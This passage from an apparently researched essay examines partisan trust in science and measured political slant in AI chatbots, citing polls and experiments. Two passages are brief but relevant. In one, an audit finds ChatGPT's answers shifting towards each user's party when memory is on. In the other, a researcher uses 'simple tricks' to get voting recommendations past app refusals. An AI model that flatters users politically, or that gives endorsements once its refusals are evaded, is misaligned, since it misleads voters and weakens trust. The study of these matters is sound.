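| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

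All four losses among Trump supporters are statistically significant, but only the first of the gains among Biden supporters is. Without the message, Trump supporters rated the journal's knowledge 0.39 standard deviations lower than Biden supporters did. With it, the difference was 1.35.

The loss of trust also affected what people chose to read. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles from several sources on how well vaccines worked against new variants. The message reduced the share of Trump supporters who asked for *Nature*'s article from 37% to 23%, but did not clearly change Biden supporters' requests. The endorsement did little or nothing to change anyone's opinion of how the two candidates would handle the pandemic.

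Among Trump supporters, the journal's reputation for knowledge fell further after the endorsement than its reputation for fairness, perhaps because they already doubted its fairness. Partisan suspicion can evidently affect trust in a source's competence as well as its motives.

The effect was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure the journal had made one. This suggests that many participants were drawing an inference about the journal, as citizen A did in the deficit example, because they had learned something new about its politics.

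The experiment measured reactions within a single survey, so it can't show how long they last. It also can't separate the effect of the endorsement from that of the criticism of Trump that came with it. It showed the editorial to people who might otherwise never have heard of it, so the actual damage in 2020 was probably smaller than the measured effect.

*Nature* defended itself in a new editorial, acknowledging the potential loss of trust but arguing that "inaction has costs, too" and that it could not stay silent given Trump's record. Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023) quotes the reply and objects that the journal had no evidence that it had changed any minds. The defence works better as a claim about duty, since an editor might feel obliged to speak even if no reader votes differently. But the loss of trust also affects other scientists, who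 had no say in the decision.

In *Partisan Science is Bad for Science and Society*, Pielke thinks political advocacy by scientists is healthy for democracy, but that journals and universities should not make partisan politics a main way of engaging the public. *Science shouldn't be political* would allow institutions to get involved in politics in the rare cases where science gains more than it loses in public trust. *Nature*'s endorsement would probably fail that test, because Zhang found a clear loss and hardly any gain.

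### Advice that contains a value judgement

Scientists seem to lose much less credibility by recommending a policy than by endorsing a candidate. In an experiment published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a report of a finding to a call for a specific policy. The scientist lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and not when he called for limits on emissions from coal-fired ones.

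An expert's medical advice could also persuade people in both parties during the pandemic. *Endorsements vs. information* describes an experiment from October 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine was available. Support for the vaccine from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised people's intention to get it by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. Support from Trump lowered it by about nine points and widened the gap between the parties. Trump had already been criticising Fauci for months, so the result is encouraging for experts who stick to medical advice.

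Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) reports a Pew survey in which Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to want scientists to take an active part in policy debates. A scientist who recommends a policy can therefore lose trust even among Republicans who accept the evidence.

School closures severely tested the line between advice and advocacy. Suppose keeping a district's schools closed for a term would prevent two deaths, but 10,000 pupils would each lose two months of learning. Researchers can estimate both figures, but no study can establish how much learning is worth one life. Anyone who claims science requires the closure has already judged that preventing the deaths is worth the lost learning, perhaps without noticing.

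Francis Collins, who led the National Institutes of Health during the first two years of the pandemic, said in 2023 that health officials had made roughly this mistake. He said they had put infinite value on saving a life and none on avoiding disruption to other people's lives, including those of children kept out of school.

The officials have a reasonable defence. When schools closed in March 2020, nobody knew how readily children spread the virus, and reopening a school is easier than stopping an outbreak. Fauci told the Senate that May that he gave advice only about public health and that others advised on the economy. Governors and school boards made the decisions, and they could weigh his advice against other concerns. Some medical bodies also considered the harm to children early on. In June 2020 the American Academy of Pediatrics urged that planning for the new school year start from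 the goal of having pupils in classrooms.

This defence is stronger for the spring of 2020 than for the following winter, when many European schools had reopened and researchers knew more about the risks. It also depends on the public having heard health advice as one consideration among several. *Vaccine communication* describes how Americans came to see recommendations on masks, closures and vaccines as signs of ideology, individual liberty or government overreach. Trump demanded in July 2020 that schools reopen, and the political scientists Michael Hartney and Leslie Finger found that a district's partisanship explained its plans for that autumn better than the local severity of the pandemic did.

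In 2021, emails showed that the American Federation of Teachers had suggested wording for federal guidance on reopening schools, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had adopted some of it almost verbatim. The agency replied that it routinely consults groups affected by its guidance. But the union had endorsed Biden, so critics could present a health recommendation as a favour to one side. An advisor that endorses no one can therefore still lose some of the trust it would lose by endorsing a candidate.

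No one can say how much the closures themselves reduced trust. Republican confidence in scientists fell by eight points between April and November 2020 and by another 14 by December 2021. That second period included vaccine mandates, Trump's claims of a stolen election and the arrival of a Democratic president. *Breaking Trust* blames the way officials communicated, and argues that at some point they broke nearly every rule for talking to the public about risk. Officials could have explained themselves better, but people would still have disagreed about what children's schooling was worth.

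### The CDC under two administrations

Trust in the CDC fell among Republicans first and among Democrats later. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* that the share of Republicans who trusted the agency dropped from 90% in March 2020 to 40% in September 2023. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first concerned coronavirus information and the second concerned vaccine information.

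Part of the early decline may have had little to do with party. *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024* found that the share of all adults with high confidence in the CDC fell from 82% to 68% between February and May 2020. In those months the agency sent out faulty test kits and reversed its advice on masks.

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, his health secretary. In June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. In August the White House fired the agency's director, Susan Monarez, who said she had refused to approve vaccine recommendations in advance. By January 2026 the CDC had cut the number of diseases covered by its routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11.

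Two series of polls show how trust in public health agencies has changed. KFF (2026) reports the first, and Audacy's *Trust in the CDC is at its lowest in 5 years* includes some of its September 2025 figures. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026) reports the second.

| Question and date | Democrats who trust the CDC | Republicans who trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable vaccine information, September 2023 | 88% | 40% |
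| Reliable vaccine information, September 2025 | 64% | 39% |
| Reliable vaccine information, January 2026 | 55% | 43% |
| Health recommendations, spring 2025 | 92% | 63% |
| Health recommendations, spring 2026 | 34% | 67% |

In the KFF polls, the partisan gap narrowed from 48 points to 12 while overall trust fell. In the Harvard polls, a 29-point Democratic lead became a 33-point Republican one. The results probably differ more because of the subject than because KFF asked about information and Harvard about recommendations. When KFF asked about federal agencies' recommendations on childhood vaccines, 51% of Democrats were confident in them, compared with 40% of Republicans. Many Republicans distrust some vaccines whoever recommends them, while Harvard asked about health advice in general, which includes advice popular in both parties, such as the administration's advice to eat less sugar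 and more protein.

The timing suggests that a change of president was not enough to make most Democrats distrust the CDC. In spring 2025, with Trump and Kennedy already in charge, 92% of Democrats told the Harvard pollsters they trusted its recommendations. A KFF poll in early 2025 had found some decline in Democrats' trust, but the collapse came after the dismissals and the new vaccine advice. Among Democrats who had heard about the reduced vaccine schedule, 80% told KFF it made them trust the health agencies less.

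Republicans gained surprisingly little trust in an agency their own side now controlled. According to KFF, the share of Republicans who trusted its vaccine information rose by about ten points between 2023 and early 2025 but had fallen back to 39% by September 2025. Kennedy had predicted that the new vaccine schedule would "rebuild trust in public health", but about half of the Republicans who had heard of it said it made no difference to their trust.

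Newer polls show no recovery. KFF found later in 2026 that trust in the CDC had held steady for six months. Adkins (2026), in *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*, reports that only 26% of Americans rated the agency excellent or good that September, down from 66% in 2003. Yet people can keep believing a finding after they stop trusting the agency that taught it to them. In October, KFF (2026) still found high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines across the parties, even as Trump called for splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three.

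Party control affects trust in the CDC more than trust in scientists in general, mainly through what the people in control do. Democrats lost trust in the CDC when its new leadership changed its staff and advice. Many of them may simply have noticed that the agency had become less trustworthy, since the American Academy of Pediatrics rejected the new vaccine schedule and published its own. Republicans' distrust of scientists began under earlier presidents and continued after Trump returned to office, so a conflict over values and the proper role of experts seems to explain it better than party control does.

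None of this clearly illustrates the argument's first premise. The clearest loss of trust, in Zhang's experiment, followed an endorsement rather than an unwelcome finding. The premise may still be true, but much of the distrust of scientific bodies seems to come from their recommendations, their apparent loyalties and the people who run them.

### Three kinds of question for one advisor

A voter can ask an AI advisor in one conversation whether a vaccine works, whether schools should require it and which candidate has the better health policy. Some voters may find an honest answer to the first question implausible, as with any verdict, but that risk is small for older vaccines because most people in both parties already accept that they are safe.

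How much trust an advisor loses by answering the second question depends on whether the user shares the values behind the advice. An AI advisor has an advantage over the CDC, which has to issue one recommendation for the whole country. The AI can ask how much weight a user gives to parents' freedom of choice and to preventing outbreaks, and then explain what follows from each. A user who rejects the recommendation would still have a reason to trust the facts.

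Answering the third question would probably do the most harm for the least benefit. If people treat a chatbot as they treated *Nature*, supporters of the other candidate would rely on it less for facts about vaccines, and might trust other companies' systems slightly less too. Publishing its editorials separately from its research did not protect *Nature*, and a chatbot gives facts and opinions in the same voice.

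A company could tell its chatbot never to endorse anyone, but users can still infer an endorsement if its advice on schools, taxes and guns always matches one party's platform. The company could go further and restrict the chatbot to factual questions, but that would disappoint users who want advice.

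## Measured and perceived political slant in AI systems

The main chatbots decline to tell users how to vote, so researchers have to look for a political lean in their other answers or press them to choose. Those who did this in 2025 and 2026 mostly found a lean to the left, but its size, and sometimes its direction, depended on the method.

The second premise of the argument from precedent is that AI advisors' verdicts will hurt one side more, or seem to. Two kinds of slant are relevant to this premise. Measured slant is a lean that a stated test finds in a system's answers, and perceived slant is a lean that users believe the system has. The two don't always match. In 2026 the Washington Post found that OpenAI's model gave more one-sidedly left-leaning answers than any other model it tested, but a national poll found that OpenAI had a better reputation among Republicans than among Democrats.

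### Quizzes, open answers and forced choices

The easiest way to measure a chatbot's political slant is to give it a political quiz. The chatbot responds to a series of statements by choosing from a fixed list of replies, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the quiz's scoring rules turn the replies into a position on a political scale. In 2025, Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots the 62-question Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. If a chatbot declined to answer, the researchers repeated the instruction up to five times. Most of the mainstream chatbots eventually answered and scored left of centre, but Google's Gemini consistently refused.

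Quiz results depend on where the quiz's author put the centre, and few people ask a chatbot to pick from a list of answers. The answers can also be unstable. Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social media site Gab, changed its answers to 42.5% of the questions when Brookings asked them again. A model that leans one way on general statements also may not lean that way on particular decisions. Barmettler (2026) found that 66 language models were centre-left on questionnaires, but not when they voted on Swiss referendums. Grok and models from the French company Mistral voted No on 83–94% of the referendums, regardless of which side had proposed the change. Such a model would appear to lean against whichever side had proposed more of the changes that year.

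A second method is to ask open questions and judge the answers. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined a set of quizzes with three such measures: whether a model's wording was closer to that of Democratic or Republican members of Congress, which side its policy proposals favoured, and how warmly it wrote about politicians and judges from each side. All 20 chatbot models leaned left on the combined score. Each measure has a weakness. For example, Rozado notes that phrases Democrats use often, such as "health insurance", may just be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget".

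Researchers, other AI models or members of the public can judge whether an AI model's answers are politically slanted. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that when Americans rated the answers, even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of five major models.

The third method is to force the model to choose between candidates. This can show which way the model leans, but it reveals little about how strongly. A voter who thinks the Democrat is slightly better in every race will vote for the Democrat every time, just as a devoted partisan would. A model with a slight but consistent preference could likewise pick one party in nearly 100% of races.

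### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, Schaul (2026) tested several companies' models for the Washington Post in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* He sent them more than two dozen questions through the companies' developer interfaces and limited each answer to 30 words. Academics had written the questions to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The Post also asked every question five times and used an AI model to sort the answers. Its labels matched the reporter's 98% of the time.

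OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in just one answer. It favoured abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and providing government health insurance for everyone. The model from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave only left-leaning arguments almost as often. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave wholly left-leaning ones more often.

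OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said the same of the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic objected that most people don't use its products this way and that Claude normally has more room for context. The word limit does matter, because a model that could give both sides in 300 words may have room for only one in 30. But Gemini fitted both sides into the same 30 words, so the limit can't explain the whole difference between the companies.

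The test also treats balance as the neutral answer, which is debatable. Gemini gave arguments on both sides even when asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. No other model offered a case for conquest, and most readers would probably not call those one-sided answers biased. But the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, so their answers leaned left whether neutral means balanced or close to public opinion.

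### Forcing a choice in 479 races

Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, tested two AI models on 21 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections. It asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor, three times each, with web search on. The prompt ended with "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." News reports said GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok the Republican 92% of the time. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report based on Convovo's published data and code, gives the counts behind those percentages.

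| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Picked the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other answers | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The percentages in the headlines leave out refusals and other candidates. With those included, GPT picked the Democrat 75% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 66% of the time. That is still a very large difference between two products answering the same question.

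*Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so neither model was simply naming the local favourite. Grok tended to switch to the Democrat, however, when the Republican faced a scandal, such as claims of sexual harassment.

Parikh concluded that GPT's preference comes from its training and Grok's from what it searches for and finds. He first repeated the test on 30 races with web search off and the candidates' names in the prompt. GPT picked the Democrat in 24 of them. Grok refused in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. In a full run of 479 races, with names and parties listed and each race asked three times, Grok refused every time in 441 races and GPT in 43. With search on, a Christian conservative voter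 guide appeared in the results for 39% of Grok's answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%.

The explanation for GPT is fairly convincing, because its lean remained without web search. The explanation for Grok is less convincing, because the second test changed both the wording of the question and the search setting, and either could have caused the refusals. Each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens (units of text, usually a word or part of one) that the researchers had not written and could not read. These may have included instructions about politics.

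Grok doesn't always rely on conservative sources. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models a simple, open question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the last 18 days of the campaign. Grok used the New York Times more than any other news outlet. It may have used voter guides when told to recommend a candidate because those guides make recommendations. Most pairs of models shared fewer than a tenth of their sources, even when answering the same question on the same day.

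A model can also pick up a slant from the sources it can access, without anyone intending it. During Japan's election of February 2026, researchers asked five models which party invented voters with various policy views should vote for. According to Stanford APARC, the models recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning voters because of the sources the models could access. Such a slant could change when a newspaper blocks or allows AI companies' software.

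### What ChatGPT users saw

OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface and a prompt "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation", which "doesn't reflect the experience people have" with ChatGPT. Convovo had reported that the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. Parikh replied that he later used simple tricks to get recommendations from both apps, and that these mostly matched his earlier results.

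*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton, describes an audit of ChatGPT with 160 participants in five states with close Senate races, carried out from 31 October to 3 November. Participants installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts, including "I care most about my cost of living. Who should I vote for" in a named race. The extension sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated every answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without information about which answers had used memory.

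ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so OpenAI is right that few users would see what Convovo saw. But with memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The answers changed mainly in what they emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial change in sources or tone.

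Some shifts were larger than the average. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3.

These results are preliminary, and the ratings come from AI models that may have leanings of their own. The design also measures only what memory adds, so it doesn't show how far ChatGPT leans without it. Memory might also steer an answer towards topics a user has asked about before, which the AI raters would score as flattery even though it could help the user.

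If this tilt grew, it would weaken the second premise. An advisor that leans towards each user disappoints neither party, and Gentzkow and Shapiro's work on news outlets suggests that a company could gain a reputation for accuracy this way. But Republicans and Democrats would then get different accounts of the same tariff. The tilt is currently too small to keep anyone's trust.

### Seven results for one chatbot

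The tests disagree most about Grok.

| Test | Result for Grok |
|---|---|
| Rozado, combined score, January 2025 | Left of centre, but second least slanted of 20 models |
| Public ratings of open answers, summer 2025 (Hall) | The most left-slanted major model |
| Political Compass Test, 2025 (Brookings) | Clearly further right than in earlier tests |
| Pew quiz, 2025 (Brookings) | "Establishment liberal" |
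| Answers of 30 words, June 2026 (Schaul) | More left than right, but the most right-leaning model tested |
| Forced choice with web search, October 2026 (林) | Republican in 92% of two-party picks |
| Forced choice without web search, names listed, October 2026 (林) | Refused all three times in 441 of 479 races |

Some of the disagreement must come from new versions of Grok, but that can't explain why two quizzes in the same study gave different results. A model doesn't need to have one stable ideology. Its training, the company's instructions, the wording of the question and the pages it finds all affect its answers, and their influence varies from test to test. Refusals also make slant harder to measure. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* reports that when MIT researchers asked models about the candidates in 2024, "other" or "unsure" often made up more than 40% of the answers. A score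 based on the remaining answers may therefore describe only a model's less cautious answers.

Arya's results are just as inconsistent. It was the most conservative model in both Brookings quizzes, but in the Post's test it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Brookings used Gab's paid product, while the Post used a developer interface and supplied its own instructions, so the Post's test may have left out the instructions Gab uses in its app.

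A larger problem with using any of these tests to judge the second premise is that the premise is about verdicts on facts. The Post mostly asked what the country should do, and Convovo asked whom to vote for. In the terms used for health agencies, the answers are recommendations and endorsements. A model could favour higher taxes on the rich and still correctly estimate how much they would raise.

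The best evidence on verdicts comes from X, where users can tag Grok or a rival chatbot, Perplexity, under a post and ask whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, who also ran the Community Notes study, collected about 1.7 million of these requests from February to September 2025. Both chatbots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican, which agrees with the earlier evidence from fact-checkers and Community Notes. Users chose which posts to ask about, so the ratings don't measure how often each party is wrong. But Republicans received more of the unwelcome verdicts, even from Grok, whose owner supports their party. The premise therefore seems to hold for fact-checking by AI, and it might still hold if companies removed all slant from their chatbots.

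### How AI became a party matter

In February 2024 Google's Gemini gave conservatives an example of slant when it drew historically inaccurate pictures of America's founders and of Nazi soldiers, possibly because Google had overcorrected for racial bias. In July 2025 Donald Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". A developer may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because a company broke these rules, the company may have to pay for removing the system.

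In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to change their purchasing procedures. Under the guidance, agencies mainly ask companies for documents about the model and its permitted uses, and for a way for users to report bad answers. The guidance doesn't set a test score that counts as neutral. A fixed score would have been hard to defend because the tests give such different results, but without one officials have a lot of freedom to decide which models comply.

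The order's examples of ideology come from one side. Brookings notes that they include "transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Democrats feared that the order would push AI to the right. Brookings found no sign that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had moved that way by the autumn of 2025. Critics of Grok have invoked "neutrality" against it, as the civic groups did in their letter to the budget office.

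Grok's critics also have an unusually clear case of its owner changing an answer. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day a new version gave low birth rates as the answer. Musk needed nobody's approval, and most users would never have known about the change if he had not announced it. By contrast, Trump had to dismiss the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in public, and her staff kept using the same methods.

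Complaints from the left tend to be about owners. Musk has given more than $445 million to support Republicans in the 2026 midterms, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Bot Mutiny. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman used to give mainly to Democrats but has supported more Republicans in recent years, and said he would not put money into the 2026 elections. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump group in 2025, and activists responded by campaigning for people to cancel ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that donations changed any model's answers.

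Some Democrats complain about the answers too. In *How AI Candidate Comparisons Hurt Democratic Challengers*, Labandibar (2026) describes asking ChatGPT for a "neutral" comparison in an Ohio congressional race. ChatGPT began with the incumbent's record and pointed out that the challenger had none. This is one example rather than a test, and Labandibar is a volunteer who helps candidates become more visible to chatbots. But a preference for incumbents would hurt whichever party has more challengers, and none of the slant tests measured it.

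An AI system can also seem biased when it declines to answer. Days before the midterms, some people who asked Google's AI search who had won the 2020 presidential election got only a suggestion to look at official reports. Novak (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Tell You How to Vote*, called the reply a "non-response", and Google said it was fixing the problem. Most Republicans doubted that Joe Biden had legitimately won, so others saw the reply as a concession to Republicans.

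A few companies openly sell to one political side. Gab says that it built Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles". Truth Social, which Trump's media company owns, offers a chatbot called Truth Search that runs on Perplexity's technology and cites a handful of mostly conservative outlets. Its answers were still left-leaning on both Brookings quizzes. Users may trust it because of its name and sources, even though they don't get the politics they expect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that researchers and AI companies expect political campaigns to build chatbots that voters can question directly.

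### Trust in answers, companies and the technology

Polls that ask about "trust in AI" can mean at least three things, and the partisan gap is different for each.

Democrats and Republicans trust AI chatbots about equally for political information. In a survey of 2,954 Americans in October 2025, about one in ten people in each party said they trusted them most of the time or just about always. More than half of Democrats said they trusted traditional media that often, compared with about a quarter of Republicans. Shin (2026), in *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*, concludes that partisan divisions have "not yet fully extended" to chatbots.

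Trust in chatbots may be too low for a wide partisan gap to appear. Only 12% of respondents trusted them. If respondents were split evenly between two parties and everyone who trusted chatbots belonged to the same one, the gap would still be only 24 points. Republicans and Democrats may also distrust chatbots for different reasons, Republicans because of the answers and Democrats because of the owners, and a survey that measures only how much people trust chatbots would not show this.

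*Most Americans don't trust AI for news* (2026), from the news service The Center Square, reports a poll in which 39% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats trust AI "a great deal" for accurate and unbiased information on politics and current events. These figures almost certainly combine "a great deal" with a weaker answer such as "some". In the same poll, 57% of voters chose one of the two distrustful answers, so if about 35% trusted AI a great deal, only about 8% would be left for every milder answer and for people who were unsure. If the answers were combined, Republicans lead by five points in at least some trust, which is close to what chance could produce in samples of about 1,000 people from each party.

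Trust in chatbots is even lower on the subject of government. In the summer of 2026, 7% of Americans told AP-NORC that they had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in chatbots' information about the government, and 71% had little or none. Chatbots ranked last among 15 sources, behind businesses and social media. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in the reliability of AI's information in general fell from 64% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. But the share who expect AI to do society more harm than good rose from 44% to 52% over the past year.

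The parties differ more clearly in their views of the companies and of the government's ability to control them. The figures below are from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) and include people who lean towards a party among its supporters.

| Share with little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
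| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 53% | 65% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 61% | 74% |

The partisan gap over regulation reversed after Trump returned to office, as the gap in trust in federal agencies did. The gap over companies has grown from almost nothing in 2024 to 12 points. Neither question is about political bias, and nothing suggests that Democrats lost confidence because an AI gave them an answer they disliked.

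In May 2026 the Axios Harris poll of company reputations found the same shift. Axios reports that OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of Meta, X and the chip maker Nvidia also moved apart. The gap for Anthropic was only one point, although the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

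In the Harris poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm their careers and wages (40% to 32%). Concerns like these could make people hostile to AI even if they have never asked a chatbot about politics.

The argument from precedent predicts that Republicans should be losing trust faster, because measured slant and fact-checks on X both go mostly against them. Instead, Democrats have become the more suspicious party. One reason may be that few people have seen many verdicts from AI. Estimates of how many Americans have used it for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on the question, and most of what they read was probably harmless. For now, people seem to judge AI mostly by who owns it, who is in power and what it might do to their jobs. The second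 premise could still be right about the verdicts, but those verdicts have not yet had much chance to affect trust.

### Rival models or AI as such

Rozado warned in January 2025 that political slant in AI models could divide the public in two ways. If all the models leaned the same way, some people would accept AI as an authority and others would see it as a tool of manipulation. If the models leaned in different directions, people might choose whichever one agreed with them.

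There are early signs of the second. In their study of X, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that Republicans were more likely to ask Grok and Democrats to ask Perplexity. Unlike polls about trust, this is evidence of what people do. But it covers only people who publicly ask chatbots to check posts on X, which Musk owns and where Grok is the in-house chatbot. Some Democrats may have chosen Perplexity just to avoid Musk.

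The reputation scores suggest that people outside X also distinguish between companies, since OpenAI has a wide partisan gap and Anthropic hardly any. But if users chose by measured slant, Democrats, rather than Republicans, would prefer OpenAI. Owners and their politics probably matter more, and most users can't easily find out how a model leans.

The Pew figures suggest that Democrats are more doubtful than Republicans about AI itself. The gap is still much narrower than the one over traditional media, and majorities in both parties lack confidence in AI companies. Sean Westwood, who runs the Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth College, told Schaul that neither party trusts AI to be neutral and that both are keeping it "at arm's length from their votes".

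Sorting between models seems the more likely outcome as people use AI more. A Republican who distrusts the Congressional Budget Office has no other official scorekeeper to turn to, but a voter who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another in seconds without giving up the convenience of AI. That would produce a partisan gap for each model and perhaps very little gap for AI in general, so a poll about "AI" could miss it. These loyalties might not last. OpenAI's partisan gap grew by 11 points in two years, and a new owner or a quarrel with a president could change it again.

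## What happens to AI advice when it is called partisan

The third premise of the argument from precedent is that people discount advice from an AI they think is partisan, just as they do with a human institution they think is partisan. But someone who thinks a chatbot favours the other party may still follow its advice. Polls can't test the premise well, because people who call chatbots biased may differ from everyone else in many other ways. An experiment avoids this problem because researchers can randomly choose who is told that a chatbot is biased.

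### A warning before the conversation

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ran such an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. They looked for people who held at least one of six popular beliefs that most academic economists reject:

- The federal government should cut spending in hard times, as a household would.
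- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
- Each job an immigrant takes means one less for a citizen.
- Trade deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

In the initial sample, 93% of people qualified by holding at least one of these beliefs. Each participant discussed one of their beliefs with ChatGPT in three rounds. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence. Before and after the discussion, participants rated how strongly they held the belief on a scale from 0 to 4.

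Just before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens. The first was blank. The second explained that companies try to make chatbots balanced but that none is perfectly neutral. The third, a "light" warning, said ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Republicans read about material from mainstream media and universities, and Democrats about material from cable news, X and conservative websites.

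The fourth, a "heavy" warning, added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a leading politician from the other party. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticised their party. Both sets of claims were true, so a critic could honestly link the same chatbot to either party.

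| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in belief, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Blank | 1.20 |
| General note about bias | about 1.17 |
| Light warning | 0.93 |
| Heavy warning | 0.86 |

The heavy warning reduced persuasion by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%), and the light warning reduced it by 23%. Among people who had held their belief strongly, 34.4% of those who saw the blank screen gave it up completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the heavy warning. But people who had just read that ChatGPT was biased against their party still changed their views almost three-quarters as much as those who saw the blank screen.

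The heavy warning may have reduced ChatGPT's effect by somewhat more than 28%, because the study had no group that skipped the conversation to show how much answers would have changed without it. People qualified by giving a fairly strong answer, and such answers tend to be milder the second time. If 0.20 of the fall would have happened without ChatGPT, its own effect was 1.00 without a warning and 0.66 with the heavy warning, a reduction of 34%.

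People who saw the heavy warning wrote more than the others and argued more, according to an AI model that compared pairs of transcripts. The researchers found little sign that people dismissed ChatGPT's points without considering them, although their measure of dismissiveness was less reliable.

DiGiuseppe and Robison think the arguing fits motivated reasoning. It also fits reasonable caution, and two other results seem to favour caution as the explanation. The warnings worked whether or not the belief matched the position of the participant's party, and they had no clearly larger effect on strong partisans. If party loyalty were the main cause, both the party's position and the strength of partisanship should have made a difference.

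The effect also did not clearly differ between Republicans and Democrats. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, as one would expect after years of complaints about "woke" AI. The warnings removed most of that difference by making Democrats suspicious too.

The heavy warning also lowered people's opinion of AI more generally. It reduced their trust in chatbots' reliability by 0.10 standard deviations and their willingness to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again by 0.20. Support for policymakers using AI to look up subjects outside their expertise fell the most, by 0.24. This last measure is closer to legitimacy than to trust, so a senator who consults a chatbot might face objections from voters who still use it themselves.

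### Suspicion without a party

A warning can reduce a chatbot's influence without mentioning a party. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt chatbots to persuade or manipulate, and that a chatbot may present only one side. Participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds about housing policy or another political question. The warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%. Some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

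The 48% figure may overstate the effect. On a 100-point scale, the warnings reduced the average shift of 8.4 points by about two points, or about a quarter. The two calculations weight the experiments differently.

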